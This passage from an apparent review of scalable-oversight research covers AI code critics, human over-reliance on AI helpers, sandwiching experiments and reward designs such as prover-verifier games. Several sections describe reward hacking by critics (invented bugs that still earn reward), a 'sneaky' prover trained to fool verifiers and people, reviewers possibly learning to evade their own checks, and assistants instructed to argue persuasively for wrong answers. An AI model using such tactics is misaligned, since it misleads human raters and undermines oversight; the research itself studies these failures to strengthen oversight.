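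The paper's appendix describes a direct test of whether critiques help people reach correct verdicts. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. The results were "broadly negative", and the critiques brought no significant improvement. The critic was an early version without the search. To find problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, the team had generated many solutions, but it produced only one critique for each, and critics could not spot the resulting bugs. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a critic can do well on planted bugs and earn high ratings without making people's verdicts more accurate on hard problems.

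### Naming the bug and getting the verdict right

Since planted bugs come with a description, a developer could reward a critic for naming the known bug. The path check from the beginning of this report illustrates how this differs from rewarding a correct verdict. Suppose the known bug is that the code allows access to "/safedir_old". The correct verdict is to reject the code because it is faulty.

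| Critique | Rater's response | Reward for naming the known bug | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the known bug | Believes it and rejects the code | 1 | 1 |
| Names the known bug | Disbelieves it and accepts the code | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a crash on long file names | Believes it and rejects the code | 0 | 1 |
| Names the weakness with symbolic links, which is real but not on record | Believes it and rejects the code | 0 | 1 |

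When the rater disbelieves a true critique, a reward for naming the bug doesn't encourage the critic to explain the bug better. A verdict-accuracy reward does, because the critic can score higher by adding an example path that the rater can try. But a verdict-accuracy reward also encourages critiques like the invented crash, which lead the rater to reject faulty code for a false reason. The programmer who receives the review may then fix a crash that never happens and leave the security hole open.

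CriticGPT's reward would probably have penalized the invented crash, because contractors rated critiques with the bug description in front of them and looked for fake problems. It would not have detected the rater's disbelief. A developer could combine the two criteria by rewarding the critic only when the rater rejects the code and identifies the known bug. The disbelieved critique and the invented crash would then earn nothing, but so would a critique that reports the symbolic-link weakness, unless someone checks faults that aren't on record.

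The two rewards can also rank critics differently, because a reward for naming known bugs doesn't depend on what a critic says about sound code. Suppose raters judge 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones. A thorough critic names the known bug in 80 of the faulty programs. With its help, raters reject 75 faulty programs, but its false alarms also lead them to reject 40 sound ones. A selective critic names the known bug in only 65. With its help, raters reject 70 faulty programs, including some whose bugs they find themselves, and 10 sound ones. The thorough critic names more bugs, but raters reach 160 correct verdicts with the selective critic and only 135 with the thorough one. If only 5% of programs were faulty, raters would be right about 89% of the time with the selective critic and 61% with the thorough one.

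### AI code reviewers since CriticGPT

CriticGPT saw short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding system, Codex. This reviewer can read all the files in a project and run code. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

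The team deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. It wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximize

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a true comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being correct. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 54%. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

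This comes closer to measuring usefulness than CriticGPT's ratings did, but it assumes that the developer who checks a comment reaches the right conclusion. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and it took her an hour of close study to learn that it was right. Developers with less time would presumably have dismissed those comments.

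Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments inside OpenAI, and that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive. Both figures measure approval more than accuracy, since a developer can act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug. Later bug reports would be better evidence, and the team says that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but it gives no figures and describes no comparison group. It also warns that developers may treat a review with no comments as proof that code is safe. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the team watches for signs that it is learning to write code that gets past its own checks.

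Acceptance varies widely elsewhere. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were more likely to act on comments that were concise and included a code snippet. A critic rewarded when developers change their code might therefore learn to write short comments with easy fixes, whether or not those fixes matter.

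AI reviewers have quickly become better at finding bugs on their own. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that developers on real projects had caught during review or after the change went in. Their main test covers 1,000 changes to open-source projects. The best AI reviewer named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught during review but only 64.2% of those found later. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more bugs could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project.

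This test is more realistic than one that uses planted bugs in short programs, but it still rewards naming a known bug. Four false comments don't lower a reviewer's score if the fifth is right. The test also has no human raters.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a smaller study, shows how much results with planted bugs depend on the choice of bugs. It used sets of five Python functions, each with one bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When recognizing the bug required knowledge of the field in which the code would be used, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate (estimate it from nearby values). In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct. A rater who followed those reviews would have gained false confidence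 in the faulty part.

### Measured effects on human reviewers

Controlled studies of people are much rarer than tests of AI reviewers alone. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs containing planted issues. Developers worked without help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the reviews that listed every issue, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told developers they were generated automatically.

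Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported more low-severity issues with its help than unaided developers did, but not more high-severity ones, and they weren't more confident in their reviews. They also concentrated on the lines mentioned in the automatic review, while unaided developers commented on a wider range of locations in the code. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

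Narrowed attention can cancel the benefit of an AI reviewer. Suppose a developer finds 40% of serious bugs alone, an AI reviewer also finds 40%, and their successes are independent. If the developer checks the AI's comments and still searches the rest of the code as carefully as before, together they find 64%. If the developer looks only where the AI points, they find at most 40%, which is no better than working alone. With an AI reviewer that finds 72%, they find 83% in the first case and at most 72% in the second. A stronger reviewer makes narrow attention less harmful on average, but the bugs it misses are likely to stay in the code if the developer looks only where it points.

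*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) says the results of Tufano and colleagues show that automatic reviews are "counterproductive". That overstates the results, because developers with GPT-4's help did not find significantly fewer serious issues. The experiment had 29 participants and used reviews written by GPT-4, so it is too small and too old to show how current automated reviewers affect people's work. The finding that the reviews saved no time may hold up better, because the complete reviews imitated a tool that misses nothing.

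A randomized trial at Meta also found that checking AI output takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes the trial, in which a model drafted code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers took longer when they saw these drafts because they felt responsible for checking them. The team then collapsed the drafts by default for reviewers. The trial measured the effect of suggested fixes, so it doesn't show whether critiques help people find bugs.

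### Rewarding the critic's own verdict

Some recent critics are rewarded when their own verdict, rather than an assisted rater's, is correct. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model to read the record of an AI agent's attempt at a programming task, write an analysis and then state whether the attempt succeeded. The model received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the results of automatic tests and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after it imitated examples from a stronger model, and to 78% after reinforcement learning.

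About 66% of the attempts in the test set had succeeded, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been as accurate as the model trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning improved on that, but the final model still identified only 64% of the failed attempts, and 31% of its "no" verdicts were wrong.

The reward depends on the written analysis only through the verdict that follows it. An analysis can blame the wrong line of code and still earn +1 if the attempt failed for some other reason, as the analysis with the invented crash in the path check did. Hu and Chong plan to examine whether the analyses are coherent and grounded in evidence. Other training methods reward a critique when it leads a model to write a better revision, so the content of the critique matters more directly, but they don't involve a human reader either.

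## When help makes human raters more accurate and when they only defer

Experiments on questions with known answers can measure whether help makes people's verdicts more accurate. Most studies of bug finding did not measure this. But higher accuracy alone does not show whether raters checked the answer or just adopted the helper's conclusion.

### Copying a helper that is usually right

Suppose a helper gives a verdict on each of 100 answers and is right about 90 of them. The table compares a rater working alone, a rater who always agrees with the helper, and a rater who checks what the helper claims.

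| | Correct where the helper is right (of 90) | Correct where the helper is wrong (of 10) | All correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Always agrees | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks | 85 | 6 | 91 |

The rater who always agrees gains 20 points of uplift without checking anything. The rater who checks gains only one point more, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 13,500 verdicts from each rater. Comparing the two on the ten answers the helper gets wrong shows the difference much faster. The rater who always agrees misjudges all ten, including four they would have judged correctly alone, which is over-reliance.

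A developer needs to know the assisted rater's accuracy both when the helper is right and when it is wrong, and needs the unaided rater's results for comparison. If the helper is wrong on ten of 100 cases, a rater who always contradicted it would get those ten right and the other 90 wrong, so accuracy on the helper's mistakes is not enough by itself.

Always agreeing with the helper can be sensible for a rater who has no way to do better. But a rater who always agrees adds nothing, and the developer could use the helper's verdicts directly. A verdict-accuracy reward is nearly the same for both raters, with the helper averaging 0.90 with one and 0.91 with the other.

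### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant. The test used *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get the model to do the task reliably without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They are supervising a system that knows more than they do, but the experts can tell whether they succeeded.

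Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from high school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, the reading questions described earlier, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. All the questions had four choices. Each participant answered 100 questions with a chat assistant from Anthropic and then another 100 without it.

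| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The sample was small, with five people per task. The team also excluded one person from each task who did better than the model without its help, since sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model.

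A person with the model beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tasks, so participants were not just copying its answers. But they could have gained much of that lead without checking the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 exam questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, the pair's expected score is 40 + 39 = 79. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97, so the pair's lead over the model shrinks from 14 points to 2.

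Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts from Bowman's team. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and they were most accurate when they sent none. If the gain came from cross-examining the model, one might expect the opposite. The evidence is only suggestive, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard.

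The reading questions give better evidence that participants checked the model's claims. Participants could not already know the answers, and the transcripts showed no link between conversation length and accuracy. Several participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story for it. With help, the average gap between participants' stated confidence and their actual accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on the reading questions, but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions, where they had nothing to check the model's claims against.

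### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of that paper, describes a preliminary experiment in which participants could rarely rely on their own knowledge. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. After chatting with it for about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55% before the chat, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers.

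Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model's original answer was wrong. However, their probability estimates had a larger squared error.

The researchers examined the 72 cases in which a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the correct answer when the participant asked. A correct verdict on a question the model originally got wrong is therefore evidence of checking only if the model was also wrong in its conversation with the rater.

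The main experiment removed this uncertainty by showing everyone the same fixed answers from GPT-4, 75% of which were correct. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

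Participants given GPT-4's list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. One reason is that the list was often unhelpful. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

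The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. An individual rater can reasonably become more confident for this reason. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A rater who finds no contradiction should raise the probability to 79%, and one who finds a contradiction should lower it to 50%. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall, in this example to about 71%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were giving too much weight to evidence for the model's answer or too little to evidence against it.

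This does not quite prove over-reliance, because no group did the research without first seeing the model's answer, and such a group might have done worse. Comparing raters' accuracy with what they would have achieved by copying the model is still informative, and Recchia and colleagues recommend it as a standard test for oversight methods. It would make a poor reward, though, because a helper rewarded for the rater's accuracy minus the accuracy of its own verdict could gain by announcing a wrong verdict and supplying evidence that led the rater to the right one.

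### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, detail the Google DeepMind fact-checking work that Bridgers had outlined in her talk. They compared many ways of presenting the same help to raters, who judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and the ground truth for each was the majority judgment of three trained fact-checkers.

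The helper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The helper was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

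Raters can add little when an AI system is so much more accurate overall, so the team looked for sentences on which raters still did better. The helper's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. It was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. Using the raters' vote on those sentences and the helper's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The team had chosen the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

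The next experiment tested which form of help improved raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. It had ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the helper's output.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Where the helper was right | Where the helper was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
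| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row and the helper's accuracy of 60.5%. When the helper was right, raters did best with the full output, but when it was wrong, they did far worse than unaided raters. Without the reasoning and verdicts, raters still benefited when the helper was right, and its mistakes did not measurably lower their accuracy. This reduced output was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall.

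Raters still over-relied on the full output when it included the helper's confidence, even though that confidence was never above 62% for these sentences. They also over-relied when they saw only a verdict and a confidence level. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. Showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts also made little difference, perhaps because raters ignored so much text. Offering to double raters' pay for high accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the full output.

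Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the helper's final verdict was right, but the helper can quote good evidence and still reach a wrong verdict. Raters who saw only the quotations may therefore have had sound evidence on many of the sentences counted as the helper's mistakes. That makes showing only quotations look more robust than it would be if the quotations were misleading.

A verdict-accuracy reward can favour either the full output or quotations alone, depending on how often the helper is right. Compared with quotations alone, the full output raises raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the helper is right and lowers it by about 19 when the helper is wrong. If those figures held on other sentences, raters would do equally well with either display when the helper is right 74% of the time. With a helper that is right 90% of the time, they would score about 82% with the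 full output and 78% with quotations alone. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help outperformed quotations on sentences where the helper was more confident. A developer who trains a strong helper on an ordinary mix of tasks may therefore reward it for stating conclusions, and even overstating its confidence can raise accuracy. Training on cases where the helper is often wrong would instead favour showing evidence.

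To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team repeated the test of quotations with 264 people. Combining their votes on the doubtful sentences with the helper's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters. But the repeat was open to people who had taken part before, and the unaided ratings came from the first round, so practice may explain some of the gain.

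A third round supports that suspicion. By then, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. When the assisted and unaided groups ran at the same time, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without help. Seeing the helper's full output and confidence level lowered raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work between people and the helper was still more accurate than using the helper alone, but help no longer made practised raters more accurate. A helper trained with novices could learn behaviour that makes experienced raters less accurate.

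### Deliberately wrong help

As helpers improve, they make too few mistakes for researchers to tell whether raters are checking their answers. If a helper is right 95% of the time, a developer needs about 2,000 answers to collect 100 mistakes. Researchers can instead supply wrong help on purpose.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with a known answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In some groups the assistant was right in all of the first four conversations, and in others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original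 answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Last question | Correct answers revealed after each conversation? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
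| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants never saw the correct answers, four wrong arguments in a row did not make them more cautious. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, people were 95% confident on average in their original answers to the last question. Those answers were correct, so every switch was a mistake. Without feedback, 48% switched even though the assistant had been wrong every time. The 10-point difference from the rate for an assistant with a perfect record could easily be due to chance.

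Feedback protected people from a bad assistant but made them more likely to accept a good one's occasional errors. After seeing the good assistant proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice. An assistant that people have learned to trust can therefore do more harm when it is wrong, and average accuracy hides this harm because such errors are rare.

Asking people whether they trust a helper is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow it. In the second experiment, participants rated how often each assistant was wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the assistant that had always been wrong a somewhat higher rating than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0), but followed both equally.

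Jones and colleagues also combined the four experiments to see whether true arguments persuaded people more than false ones. They included only conversations where the truth of the argument did not depend on the assistant's earlier record. True arguments had an advantage of about 17 points among people who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point among those who were 50% confident. People can resist a false argument when they already know something about the question, but those who most need help are the least able to judge whether it is good.

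Conditions in these experiments were harsher than in ordinary use. Participants could not look anything up, conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute, and the assistant was free to invent facts. The rates of persuasion therefore don't predict how often people will accept an honest helper's mistakes, but they are more relevant to a helper that training has made persuasive.

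Deliberately wrong help can also be too easy to detect. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The right answer is day 9. When the assistant had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. A rater who resists such arguments may still accept the subtler mistakes a helper makes naturally.

A developer could mix a few realistic wrong messages into raters' normal work and ask for a verdict before and after each message. It could then measure how often raters keep a correct verdict when the message is wrong, and how often they correct a mistaken one when the message is right. A rater who always agrees with the message scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and a rater who ignores the messages scores the reverse. The developer would have to keep the wrong messages rare and delay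 telling raters about them, because raters who learn to expect wrong messages may start to distrust correct ones too.

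## Training helpers on what a reader concludes

Training a helper by reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than a study of human raters collects. Band and colleagues trained theirs for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or about 768,000 in total. When they later hired crowdworkers for a test, they allowed three minutes and paid $0.85 per paragraph. At that rate, using human readers for the training run would have taken 38,400 hours and cost about $650,000. The team therefore trained with a *simulated reader*, a model used in place of the human rater, and used people only to test the result.

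### From a trivia question to a reward

Band and colleagues wanted a model to write paragraphs that show readers how likely each claim is to be true. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The developer takes a question with a known answer from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.
2. Another model turns the question into an open request that begins "Write a paragraph about".
3. The helper writes the paragraph without seeing the answer.
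4. The simulated reader sees the question and the paragraph, and forecasts the answer.
5. The helper's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the known answer.

One of the team's test questions asks what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. The trained helper wrote that there was a 50% chance it was the Maxim gun, 25% the silencer and 25% the machine gun. A reader who takes these figures at face value gives the silencer a probability of 0.25, so the reward is ln 0.25, or −1.39.

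Another version of the model, trained only for factual accuracy, stated without qualification that Maxim invented the Maxim machine gun. The reader of its paragraph gives the silencer a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the team replaced very small probabilities with 0.0001, so this paragraph would score −9.21. Both paragraphs favour a wrong answer, so a yes-or-no reward would give both zero. The log score, a proper scoring rule, is higher for the first paragraph because it expressed doubt.

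The model had to learn to express doubt before this reward could refine it. For each of 10,000 requests, the team sampled eight paragraphs from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and had Claude 2 summarize them in one paragraph stating how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same book, the summary might give that book a 75% chance. Training on these summaries produced the starting model for reinforcement learning.

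### A reader in two parts

Band and colleagues used Claude 2 as the simulated reader for testing, but querying it about every training paragraph would have been expensive, so they trained a cheaper reader to imitate its forecasts. An answer can be any string of text, so no model can list a probability for every possible answer. The team therefore used two models. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other estimates the probability of each one separately, based on the paragraph. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero.

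Because the probabilities come from separate estimates, they need not add up to 1. A paragraph that made this reader treat several incompatible answers as certain would get ln 1, or 0, whichever of them was true, and no log score is higher than that. To prevent this, the team added a *normalization term*, which subtracts

λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities|,

with λ set to 5. Suppose there are two possible answers, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. An honest paragraph has an expected log score of −0.61. A paragraph that leaves both answers at 1 would score 0 without the extra term and −5 with it. Smaller exaggerations don't pay either. Raising both probabilities by a tenth adds ln 1.1, about 0.10, to the log score but costs 5 × 0.1 = 0.50. In general, multiplying the probabilities by *Z* adds ln *Z*, which is never more than *Z* − 1, so any λ above 1 is enough. Band and colleagues prove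 that the combined score is still strictly proper.

To limit reward hacking, a separate penalty discourages the helper from drifting away from the starting model. It subtracts from the reward 0.1 times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write the paragraph than the starting model was. A paragraph that has become 1,000 times more likely loses 0.69, the same as if the reader had halved the probability of the true answer. Odd wording that happens to raise the imitation reader's forecast is usually text the starting model would seldom write, so the penalty for it is large. The penalty gives less protection against errors that ordinary wording can exploit.

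### Results with simulated and human readers

The team tested the helper on 11,313 new trivia questions with Claude as the reader, and on 1,008 with crowdworkers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's favoured answer was right. They calculated calibration error by grouping forecasts by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

| Helper | Accuracy, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader | Accuracy, people | Calibration error, people |
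|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 63.3% | 36.7 points | 59.6% | 40.4 points |
| Starting model, states confidence | 61.0% | 16.6 points | 57.4% | 16.3 points |
| Trained on the reader's forecasts | 64.7% | 10.8 points | 60.1% | 11.6 points |

The model trained for factual accuracy hardly ever expresses doubt, so its calibration error equals its error rate (100 − 59.6 = 40.4). Most of the improvement over that model comes from stating any confidence at all, which the starting model already did. The last two rows show the effect of the reward. Calibration error fell by 5.8 points with the simulated reader, a clear difference in a test of that size. It fell by 4.7 points with people, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. On biomedical questions, the error rose to 34 points with the simulated reader, though it was 62 for the model trained for factual accuracy.

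The human test was also narrower than these figures suggest. Crowdworkers saw the known answer next to the paragraph and reported how much confidence the paragraph gave its leading answer and whether that answer matched the known one. They were instructed to read the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The test therefore measured whether people can extract the stated confidence from a paragraph, not what they would believe if they read it without knowing the answer and combined it with their own knowledge.

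The way Band and colleagues chose crowdworkers also made agreement with the simulated reader more likely. They screened 117 people, kept the best 15, and later removed five whose judgments no longer agreed with Claude's. Even so, for paragraphs from the trained helper, the remaining crowdworkers' confidence had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between two crowdworkers who read the same paragraph. People therefore read the paragraphs more like each other than like Claude, which had taught the training reader.

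The reward also covers only one question per paragraph. The text about Maxim later includes a confident claim that his work "revolutionized the firearms industry", which the reward doesn't test.

### Rewarding acceptance and rejection

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a similar method, with a verdict instead of a forecast. The helper answers a trivia question in a few sentences that convey how sure it is, and a simulated listener accepts or rejects the answer. The listener had difficulty ignoring its prior knowledge when told to, so the researchers removed the answer from the text, leaving the listener to judge the wording.

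For each of 10,000 questions, the team collected ten responses and ranked them by outcome. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one ranked equally high. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest, whereas the simplest verdict-accuracy reward treats these two errors equally. The team then trained the helper on pairs of responses to make the higher-ranked one more likely and the other less likely.

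Five crowdworkers then judged pre- and post-training answers to 100 questions. The team excluded answers that a crowdworker already knew. The numbers of rejected wrong answers and correct verdicts below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
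| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Correct verdicts | 41 of 79 (52%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |

The helper gave 37 right answers both before and after training, so people's verdicts improved because they could better tell which answers to believe. This is close to what a verdict-accuracy reward should achieve, though the sample is small. Some of the gain probably came from the helper declining to answer more often, since a reader needs no skill to reject "I'm not sure". In the automatic test, it declined on 25% of questions after training, compared with under 1% before.

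When the helper did answer, it had learned to convey confidence through tone and detail. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the original model answered December and claimed to remember reading about it in school. The trained model answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its tone is informative on these questions because training tied tone to correctness. But the reader has no evidence to check, so a helper whose confidence is poorly calibrated on a new subject will mislead a reader who has learned to trust its tone.

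### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier games reward a helper for writing solutions that a less capable model can check. The approach goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which proved that some versions of the game lead to better outcomes than others and tested the approach on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution *legible* if a person or another trusted system can follow it well enough to spot any error.

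A large model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a smaller one, the *verifier*, estimates whether the answer is correct. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on labelled solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, telling it at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In both roles, the prover should write solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but the sneaky prover's solutions should be wrong.

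A solution that suits the prover's assigned role always gets a higher reward than one that does not. Among solutions that suit the role, the reward rises with the verifier's score. The table compares this reward with the others, simplifying the verifier's score to acceptance or rejection.

| Reward | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
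| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Best | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Helpful prover | Best | Second | Below both | Below both |
| Sneaky prover | Below both | Below both | Best | Second |

The helpful prover therefore gets an approval reward only when its solution is correct. A prover that has made a mistake gets no reward for making the mistake easy to see. This reward is reasonable for a system that should solve the problem, but it doesn't teach the system to warn readers when it is unsure.

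The sneaky prover makes the verifier harder to fool, because a verifier that saw only sincere attempts could learn to accept anything that looks like a good solution. Kirchner and colleagues want two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models are more limited and choose their words partly at random, so the researchers aimed for approximate versions of both properties.

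When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to be correct, it became the most accurate but wrote solutions that people with limited time found difficult to evaluate. In the experiment described earlier, Wen and colleagues also found that training on correctness alone left readers unsure. The game produced more legible solutions, but their accuracy fell between that of the starting model and that of the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

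The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. Over successive rounds of the game, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Solutions that are easy for a small verifier to check are therefore easier for people too, even though human judgments did not affect the reward. But errors that a small verifier misses are also harder for people to notice, so a developer who runs this training gets a model that is increasingly good at deceiving people, along with the helpful one.

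The result is particularly relevant to oversight because the verifier could see the whole problem and its only disadvantage was lower ability. But grade-school problems have answers that a program can check, and the researchers used those answers to train both models.

### A helper that sees the answer

In all these methods, the helper has to judge what is true. Cetin and colleagues (2025) removed that task in their work on reinforcement-learned teachers by giving the teacher both a question and its answer. The teacher writes an explanation for a student model, and its reward rises with the probability that the student assigns to the answer after reading the explanation. Since the teacher could raise that probability by stating the answer, the reward also penalizes steps that would seem implausible to a student who had seen only the question.

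| Method | What the helper knows | Reader during training | What raises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Not shown the answer | A model that imitates Claude | Probability given to the known answer |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Not shown the answer | A listener that cannot see the helper's answer | Right answers accepted, wrong ones rejected |
| Kirchner and colleagues, helpful prover | Not shown the answer | A small verifier, retrained each round | A correct solution, then the verifier's score |
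| Reinforcement-learned teachers | Shown the answer | A student model | Probability given to the known answer, through plausible steps |

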